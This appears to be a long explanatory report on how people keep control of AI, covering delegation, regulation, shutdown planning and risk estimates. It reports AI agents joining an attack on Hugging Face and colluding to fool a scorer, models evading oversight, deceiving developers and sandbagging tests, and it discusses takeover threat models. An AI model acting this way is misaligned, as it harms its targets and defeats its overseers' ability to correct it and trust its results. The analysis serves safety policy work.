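People may also delegate their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might come away with false beliefs, adopt values that were not really their own, or act against their own values. Deferring to the model did not count on its own. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that people are still in control.

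Organisations can transfer authority in the same unplanned way. Interviews with 14 security and AI specialists for *Signals in the Noise* suggested that as agents prove useful, the people in charge review the agents' work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. A sample this small can't show how common this is, but it gives organisations some reason to monitor how staff respond to an agent as well as what the agent does.

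### Wouldn't a well-behaved AI warn people?

Many critics accept that AI could take over most work but doubt that this would disempower everyone if AI systems did what their users wanted. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, argues that leaders could ask a truthful AI whether their choices would lead to disaster, and would have strong selfish reasons to act on the answer. It adds that only a few governments and companies would need to agree, and that AI could help them negotiate and check one another's compliance.

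A warning would help if people were drifting because they didn't understand the risk, but it would be less useful to the insurance firm. An AI could truthfully tell the firm's managers that the whole industry will regret dropping human review, and that their own firm will eventually run out of money if it alone keeps review. The managers need an agreement with their rivals, and whether AI would make such agreements easy is one of the main points in dispute.

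People may also ignore or avoid warnings. Australian government lawyers had doubts about Robodebt before it began, but it still ran for more than four years. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a world where people come to prefer AI products that play down long-term risks, because accurate ones make them feel criticised. Claude's users gave higher ratings to potentially harmful conversations, which makes this scenario more believable, though a chat about someone's personal life is very different from national policy.

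According to the same critique, people would have time to respond because gradual problems are easier to study than a sudden takeover. This is true where people monitor what they are losing. But the insurance firm's decision was easiest to reverse when its drawbacks were hardest to see, as in Collingridge's dilemma. A gradual loss of control may also take only a few years.

### Who would still own everything?

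A second objection is that people would keep their property and votes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if some did earn money, governments could tax it heavily. Owners could let AI invest for them without watching every trade, so competition gives them no reason to give up ownership.

Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud answered in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that ownership has failed to protect powerful people before. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the new wealth went to others. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads.

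These examples show that people can keep formal rights after losing real influence. But aristocrats lost their influence to industrialists and kings lost theirs to parliaments, so the examples don't show that humans as a whole can lose influence. For that to happen, AI systems would have to control resources in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz expects this in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, because an owner who lets an AI act freely will outcompete one who insists on approving its decisions. The owner who lets the AI act freely might keep legal title to the business but no longer understand it well enough to direct it.

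*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes a similar argument about voters. Each time officials bypass human judgement, institutions become less able to exercise it, until people can still vote but lack the expertise to challenge AI systems' decisions. This is plausible for technical regulation, but less so for simple questions on which voters have recently done well, such as whether to build a data centre.

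The economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control, and expects competing AI systems to check one another as competing people do. Mowshowitz replies that no single group has steered history, but human preferences have shaped it, because systems broke down when they failed people so badly that people stopped cooperating. Checks among AI systems would not necessarily protect people, just as rivalry between companies does not protect the animals whose habitat they want.

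The critics argue persuasively that total disempowerment is unlikely if AI systems reliably serve their owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates it about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But the critique agrees that people who own little could lose their economic and political influence. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger as an account of how most people could lose control than of how everyone could.

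### Telling loss from useful delegation

Handing over decisions can also increase people's control. If control means reliably achieving one's goals, as Chin and colleagues use the term, a patient who lets a better system read a scan gains control over their health. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

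*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment by whether people can reverse it. People routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

| Test | Useful delegation | Harmful loss |
|---|---|---|
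| Switch the system off for a week | Work slows, but people keep essential services going | Essential services stop |
| Change the goal | Results change to match | People approve the change, but results stay the same |
| Test people without AI | Skill holds up or returns with practice | Skill falls and does not return |
| Estimate the cost of going back each year | Stable, and within what people could pay | Rising beyond what they could pay |
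| Follow complaints | Some lead to corrections | Officials or managers can't act on them |

The first test applies Winner's remedy on a small scale. Trying it in a hospital without preparation would be dangerous, but a hospital could run one department at a time without AI and keep the system ready as a backup.

Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures, including labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. These would show how far delegation had gone, but not whether it was harmful. Labour's share could fall to almost nothing in a society where people lived well and could still change the rules.

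In AI research, it would be worrying if researchers stopped finding planted errors in AI-written code, could no longer explain why a new model worked better, or rejected a line of research and found the company had no practical way to continue without it. Any of these would be more worrying than a fall in DeepMind's 88%, which would not be alarming in itself.

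## What do laws, governments and companies do to keep control?

Some laws are meant to preserve control by putting a person in charge of a machine with a known task, such as ranking job applications. Newer laws require the makers of general-purpose models to provide evidence that they can manage the risks, whatever people use the models for. Armies and AI companies also set rules for themselves.

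| Rule | Who must act | In force from | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 for most listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Companies that put these models on the EU market | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | The same maximum fine; the European Commission can also restrict or recall a model |
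| California's SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The US armed forces | 2012, revised 2023 | Internal discipline only |
| Company safety frameworks | The company itself | Varies | Nothing, unless a law makes the framework binding |

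### A person over a known task

Article 14 of the AI Act covers uses that the Act classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include scoring exams, sorting CVs, judging who can get a loan and running safety components in transport. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, monitor them, reverse their output and halt them "in a safe state". Overseers should also stay aware of automation bias, though awareness alone is a weak defence against it.

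If a system identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage, its user can't act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this check for border control and policing, including uses like the one that led to the wrongful arrest in Detroit.

The EU meant these rules to start in August 2026 and August 2027. It postponed them partly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Enforcement was also behind schedule. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for supervision, although the deadline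 was August 2025. There is therefore no evidence yet of how well Article 14 works.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act would probably not have applied to Robodebt. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate its output (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Robodebt's software only applied an averaging rule that officials had written. A benefits agency could therefore avoid the rules on AI by using a cruder program that does just as much harm.

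### Evidence about a model

The AI Act also requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable general-purpose models. Companies can meet these binding duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, as its chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Companies that follow the Code must always assess four risks, including loss of control, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

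The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), sets out the procedure.

1. The company describes how people could lose control of the model, considering abilities such as evading oversight or copying itself.
2. It tests the model, and tries to make sure that the model is not deliberately underperforming.
3. It compares the results with measurable risk tiers that it has set itself, and adds a safety margin.
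4. If the risk is unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. It may have to restrict or recall a model already on sale.
5. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes what would make the justification fail.

The main weakness is that the company decides how much risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators provide some check, but a company can go ahead without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. Once a model is on the market, outside evaluators should also get free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. METR had weaker terms when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

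Companies must also report serious incidents. The deadline is two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, but OpenAI found evidence of their role only on 20 July. If it had no good reason to suspect them earlier, its report was due on 25 July, two weeks after the attack.

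California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and summarize for the state the risks of using their models internally. The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, but it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Stix and colleagues list it with the EU Code among the rules that require developers to assess and mitigate loss-of-control threats.

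Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls may also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so on a literal reading, California's reporting duty would probably depend on whether the deception clause applies.

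*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable under EU law, and notes that OpenAI did tell the AI Office. It warns that future incidents may not be reportable. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was on sale, but the duties might not cover an incident that involved only models a company keeps for itself.

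### What falls between the rules

A rule like Article 14 works best when people can recognise a mistake. For example, a recruiter can reopen a rejected application and check whether the software was wrong. Nobody can list every task a general-purpose model might do, so the rules for frontier models focus instead on what a model can do and tends to do. These rules depend on tests, but models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which can make the results less reliable.

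The invoice agent described earlier shows a gap in these rules. Checking invoices is not a high-risk use, so Article 14 doesn't require anyone to oversee the agent. The model's maker must assess the model, but doesn't decide whether an accounts department gives the agent an employee's login. Under the Code, makers should consider foreseeable tools and uses, but this is a poor substitute for a rule about what access an agent should have.

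### Weapons

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war still apply. For example, attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and courts can try commanders for war crimes.

US Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and "appropriate" is as vague as "meaningful" in "meaningful human control".

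Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Their latest mandate was to draft the elements of an agreement by the end of 2026. They work by consensus, so any major military power can block a result. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the UN General Assembly for wider talks, while Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against and 15 states abstained. An agreement without the main military powers could still discourage other countries from using autonomous weapons, as the landmine ban has done with landmines, but it would not bind the powers most able to build them.

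### What companies promise

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. A typical framework contains "if-then" commitments. For instance, if a model can do most of the work of an AI researcher, the company must have certain safeguards in place before using it. Outsiders can more easily notice when a company breaks a commitment of this kind, but the company can also rewrite its framework when a commitment becomes inconvenient.

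The evidence that frameworks keep models under control is weak. OpenAI had a framework when its agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's favourable verdict on Anthropic's July models was based mainly on the models' limited abilities.

Companies sometimes give up something valuable for safety. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

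Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how quickly AI might advance, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its rivals have not stopped. If Anthropic were three days ahead of its nearest rival, a complete six-week halt would delay the first dangerous model by only three days, and if it were behind, the halt would not delay that model at all. Anthropic could still use the six weeks to make its own model safer.

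### Why pausing alone is unattractive

Suppose two companies share a market worth 10. Each can pause for safety work or continue. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally, but if only one continues, it takes the whole market. Each company that continues also creates a risk of an accident that costs each company 3 on average.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets –3, B gets 7 |
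| A continues | A gets 7, B gets –3 | A gets –1, B gets –1 |

A and B are each better off continuing whatever the other does, so both continue and each gets –1. If both paused, each would get 5. This can happen even if neither company is reckless. If a company thought it would lose more than 5 in an accident, it would pause whatever its rival did, so companies that disagree about the danger may also disagree about whether to pause. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, which could be much larger.

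A penalty of more than 2 for continuing would make pausing the better choice for both companies. If the 10 represents a year's sales, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would cost at most 0.3, far too little. Losing access to a market would matter more. Suppose a quarter of sales are in the EU, and any company that continues loses them. A company that continues alone then gets 4.5 instead of 7, which is less than the 5 it would get by pausing. If its rival continues, it gets –0.5 by pausing and –2.25 by continuing, so pausing is better whatever the rival does.

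In practice, the Commission would have to discover that a company had continued training and be willing to deprive European customers of its products. EU law also doesn't require companies to pause training whenever a rival does. But the example suggests that the power to recall a model could affect companies' behaviour much more than the power to fine them.

Real companies also face this choice repeatedly. Anthropic's delay might encourage others to slow down if they can verify it. Without a way to check, each company has reason to suspect that the others are continuing in private.

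### Planning for an emergency

If prevention fails, someone has to notice the problem, decide how serious it is and contain it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, found gaps at each stage.

Detection depends mostly on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves. Somani and colleagues note that experts disagree about which abilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs are best. They recommend agreeing on shared criteria, tracking large computing resources and protecting employees who report problems. They add that models anyone can download and modify are harder to monitor.

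Escalation means deciding when a problem needs more people, more authority or a faster response. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, warning signs appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed, corrective measures don't work and harm is widespread.

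The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it caused measurable harm to another company, which is one of the signs of level 4. An official who classified the incident by where it began might have treated it as research. A better threshold would depend on what the agents had reached and whether anyone could still stop them.

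Containment means limiting what the system can do next. Somani and colleagues warn that ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains significant resources before anyone notices. A company's plan for a misbehaving AI agent might include revoking its credentials, cutting its network connection, stopping every copy and saving the records for investigators. Staff would need to know which essential services rely on the agent, so that stopping it does not cause another emergency.

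It is less clear who could order a shutdown. A developer can switch off models on its own computers, and a data centre can cut off a customer. A victim can only block access to its own systems, as Hugging Face did. Under the AI Act, the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market, but that is different from stopping copies already running inside a company in California. Under SB 53, an emergency office receives incident reports, but the law doesn't give it the power to order a shutdown. US federal law doesn't clearly assign this power to any agency, though a president might try to use general emergency powers.

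Governments could name in advance an official who can order a shutdown, a deputy for when that official is unreachable, and a court that can quickly review the order. A government could abuse this power, for example by using it against a company that had refused it a favour. Public criteria and a short time limit on each order would reduce that risk.

Staff also need to practice their plans. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that two simulated crises revealed a gap in people's understanding of what loss of control could lead to. Somani and colleagues want developers to hold regular exercises. Without practice, an AI company's staff might improvise as badly as Knight Capital's engineers did.

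### Independent investigations

After an air crash, investigators usually have a legal right to the wreckage and records. Investigators of AI incidents have no similar right. The EU Code requires a root-cause analysis, but the company writes it. Wijk and colleagues could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited them.

METR wants companies to log all incidents in which AI agents misbehave and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers by May 2026. The investigators would ask how far the misbehaviour went, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and what in training had caused it.

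To answer these questions, they would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts earlier.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access, since investigators could leak trade secrets or expose a model to theft, but aircraft makers also have secrets. An investigator with legal powers could work on the company's premises and keep technical details confidential without letting the company choose the questions. The Code already states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to cooperate.

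### The proposed Manchester Compact

Competition between companies in different countries needs an international remedy. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", as Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Burnham cited research by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the length of cyber task AI could complete alone was at first doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and it had shortened further since.

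The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based, so a compact could reach further than EU law.

A shared principle would not change the choices in the two-company example, because each company could endorse human control and still not pause. Disclosure and independent checks might change them, if they let each company see whether the other had paused and left a company worse off for breaking its promise. Britain has not proposed penalties. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for one in September.

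*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU is also renewing its push for a global pact, hoping that the US midterm elections have made agreement more likely. In an open letter, campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament ask the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada proposed.

### Too weak, too burdensome or aimed at the wrong risks?

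The EU has the strongest enforcement powers of any authority discussed here. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests only three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and how they had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

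These are still only questions. The Commission can also evaluate a model before release or restrict access to it (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The open letter objects that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and calls for the capacity to check their claims about computing power and test results. This criticism is convincing because the Hugging Face attack showed that a company can be wrong about what its own agents are doing.

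The opposite complaint is that regulation protects large companies because only they can afford to comply. If compliance costs €5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns €10 billion, but 10% for one that earns €50 million. Lawmakers have tried to limit this effect for frontier models. SB 53's main duties apply only to large companies, and the EU Code lets smaller ones use simpler procedures.

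The complaint is more persuasive for high-risk uses, because a small firm that sells CV-sorting software must also comply with Article 14. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments mostly postponed the problem instead of fixing it. But exempting small firms altogether would be hard to justify, because faulty software does just as much harm to a wrongly rejected applicant when its maker is small.

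Critics also disagree about which risks deserve attention, and some would rather have regulators deal with discrimination and fraud than with machines that might escape control. The July attack makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as speculation, but it does not show how regulators should divide their time. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. Incident reports and independent investigations are a sensible place to start because they produce useful evidence whichever side is right.

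The frontier rules also do not cover organisations that come to depend on AI they can still switch off. Under the EU Code's definition, an insurer has not lost control if it can switch its AI off at any time but no longer employs anyone who can assess a claim. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of AI that sets prices for life and health insurance, but it does not oblige an insurer to keep enough trained staff to do the work without the system.

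## How likely is an irreversible loss of control?

A permanent loss of control over AI has never happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. Researchers instead give personal estimates, often called "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" means human extinction to some people, and the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society to others. Some estimates also assume that companies develop AI as fast as they can, while others allow for possible government action. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts p(doom) at 99% or more, while many people who work on AI would say a few per cent.

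### A chain of six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) shows how its estimate was calculated, which makes the estimate easier to dispute. It multiplies the probabilities of six premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, considered AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Such AI also makes plans, using a model of the world that includes how power over people would affect those plans.

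| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | Progress may be slower |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised tools might do the same work |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that look good enough to use | 40% | 21% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way, and tests may catch the rest |
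| 4. Some flawed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller accidents may prompt action first |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | People may still contain the systems |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | 5.1% | The systems might create a good future anyway |

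Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% in May 2022.

The result depends heavily on a few judgements. Carlsmith put premises 3 and 5 at 40% each. Raising both to 80% gives a total of 21%, and lowering both to 10% gives 0.3%. Carlsmith's low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, because companies already make money from agents that plan. Treating both as certain and leaving the others unchanged gives a probability of 9.9%. Nearly half of the original optimism therefore came from doubt about whether anyone would build the systems, rather than from confidence that people could control them.

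Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can bias the result downwards. People hesitate to call anything more than 90% likely, so the total tends to shrink as premises are added. Six premises at 90% give 53%, and ten give 35%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". When judging a later premise, people may also fail to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. Premise 5, for example, applies only if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite every earlier warning, and a society that let this happen may be worse at containing them than ours looks today. The conclusion could also be true if a premise is false, for instance if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

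Carlsmith replies that a shorter argument can leave steps unstated even though they all still have to happen. An appendix restates the case with fewer premises, but Carlsmith tried to keep the probabilities consistent with the originals, so it is not an independent check. There are also reasons to think 5% was too high. Carlsmith suspects that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong, and admits to discussing these questions mostly with people who were already worried about them. The estimate covers only active loss of control, so gradual disempowerment would be an additional risk.

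### Disaster by default

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In their view, developers can't specify what training instils, so a superintelligence would probably have goals incompatible with human survival, and people would lose a conflict with it. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first critical failure to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. They call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

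In Carlsmith's terms, this puts the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5 close to 100% once superintelligence exists. The argument depends mostly on the claim that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over to much stronger ones.

A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) pointed to misconduct by OpenAI's agents and stressed that the public learned only in August how much worse the events were than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) urged people to heed such warning signs immediately.

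The incidents support the book's claim that training does not reliably give models the goals their developers want. But the agents wrote out their plans and showed little sign of self-preservation, which is not how the book expects a superintelligence to behave. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that these agents were far from superintelligent. That is a fair answer, but it also means that good behavior by weak systems would be weak evidence against their view.

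### A danger that design can avoid

The prominent AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio also think superintelligence could be catastrophic, but they attribute the danger to a particular way of building it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that the mistake is to give a machine a fixed objective. He would instead leave it unsure what people want, as in the off-switch game. In 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the goal-free Scientist AI described earlier.

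In their view, premise 3 depends on what developers choose to build. But the leading companies have chosen to build agents, and a safe design can't protect people if it is never deployed.

Paul Christiano helped develop the training of models on human feedback. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, and wants them to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. The 50% estimate assumes that companies don't slow down, and Christiano presumably expects a better outcome if they take his advice.

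### A normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" although both transformed society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rebuild them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly for similar reasons, which would give people time to find problems and keep control.

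The events of 2026 tested this view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

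The first concession matters because slow adoption can't protect anyone from a model that breaks into other companies before its maker has released it, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

Kapoor and Narayanan think their "continuity hypothesis" has held up, because rogue agents became public knowledge while they were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm, and even the small harm they did caused a fierce reaction. They believe that known security methods would have prevented the attack, but that controlling more capable agents will take new research, and companies will have to use the results. They would put extra money into such controls before alignment, and would make companies liable for what their agents do.

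They also object to treating every rogue agent as a potential catastrophe. They would rather identify specific dangers, such as hacking, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. This gives people something definite to do, but it works only for dangers that someone has thought of. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have planned for hundreds of agents cooperating to fool a scorer.

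### What do other experts think?

The best-known survey of AI researchers is run by the research group AI Impacts. The 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%, according to the group's *FAQ*. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Other respondents were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is included in the first and can't be more likely, so these answers are not careful calculations. Gizmodo quotes a warning from the researchers who ran the survey that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

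A University College London (UCL) survey gave a very different impression by asking an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control, and 1.0% disempowerment. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%. AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4% and notes that it apparently excluded a fifth of completed forms.

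These findings are compatible, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud, which is happening now. The London survey measures what is on researchers' minds, so it doesn't show that 97% of them dismiss the danger. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculation about extinction distracts society from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. That complaint is about priorities, and it could be right whether the probability of extinction is 5% or 0.1%.

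Low response rates are a more serious problem. Worried researchers may be more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI, or busy researchers at the leading companies may be less likely to, and nobody knows how much this shifts the results. Both surveys also predate the incidents and rapid progress of 2026.

Discussion doesn't seem to bring people's estimates closer together. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of forecasting shorter-term questions) debate such risks for months. By the end, the median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which each group had given less than a 10% chance. This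 is a reason not to rely on their extinction estimates, though it doesn't show that those estimates were too low.

### How soon?

The AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI will overtake people changed sharply in November 2026. The project tracks when AI might become a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather have the AI and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given the superhuman researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

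Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

The forecasters checked the new date in several ways. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The agreement between these results offers only limited support for the date, because the methods rely on METR's study or on figures from one company. The forecasters also published quickly, and could not confidently explain why their earlier model had been so wrong.

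Another of the group's measures points to slower progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their 2025 AI takeover scenario. They estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the estimate to 75%. Yet the research speed-up from AI that they now infer from METR's findings is five months ahead of the scenario. AI may be helping researchers more than its test scores suggest, or one of the two measures may be inaccurate.

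Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo trace most of their disagreement to the "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips and data that might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Despite this gap, they agree on much else, including that society has no adequate plan.

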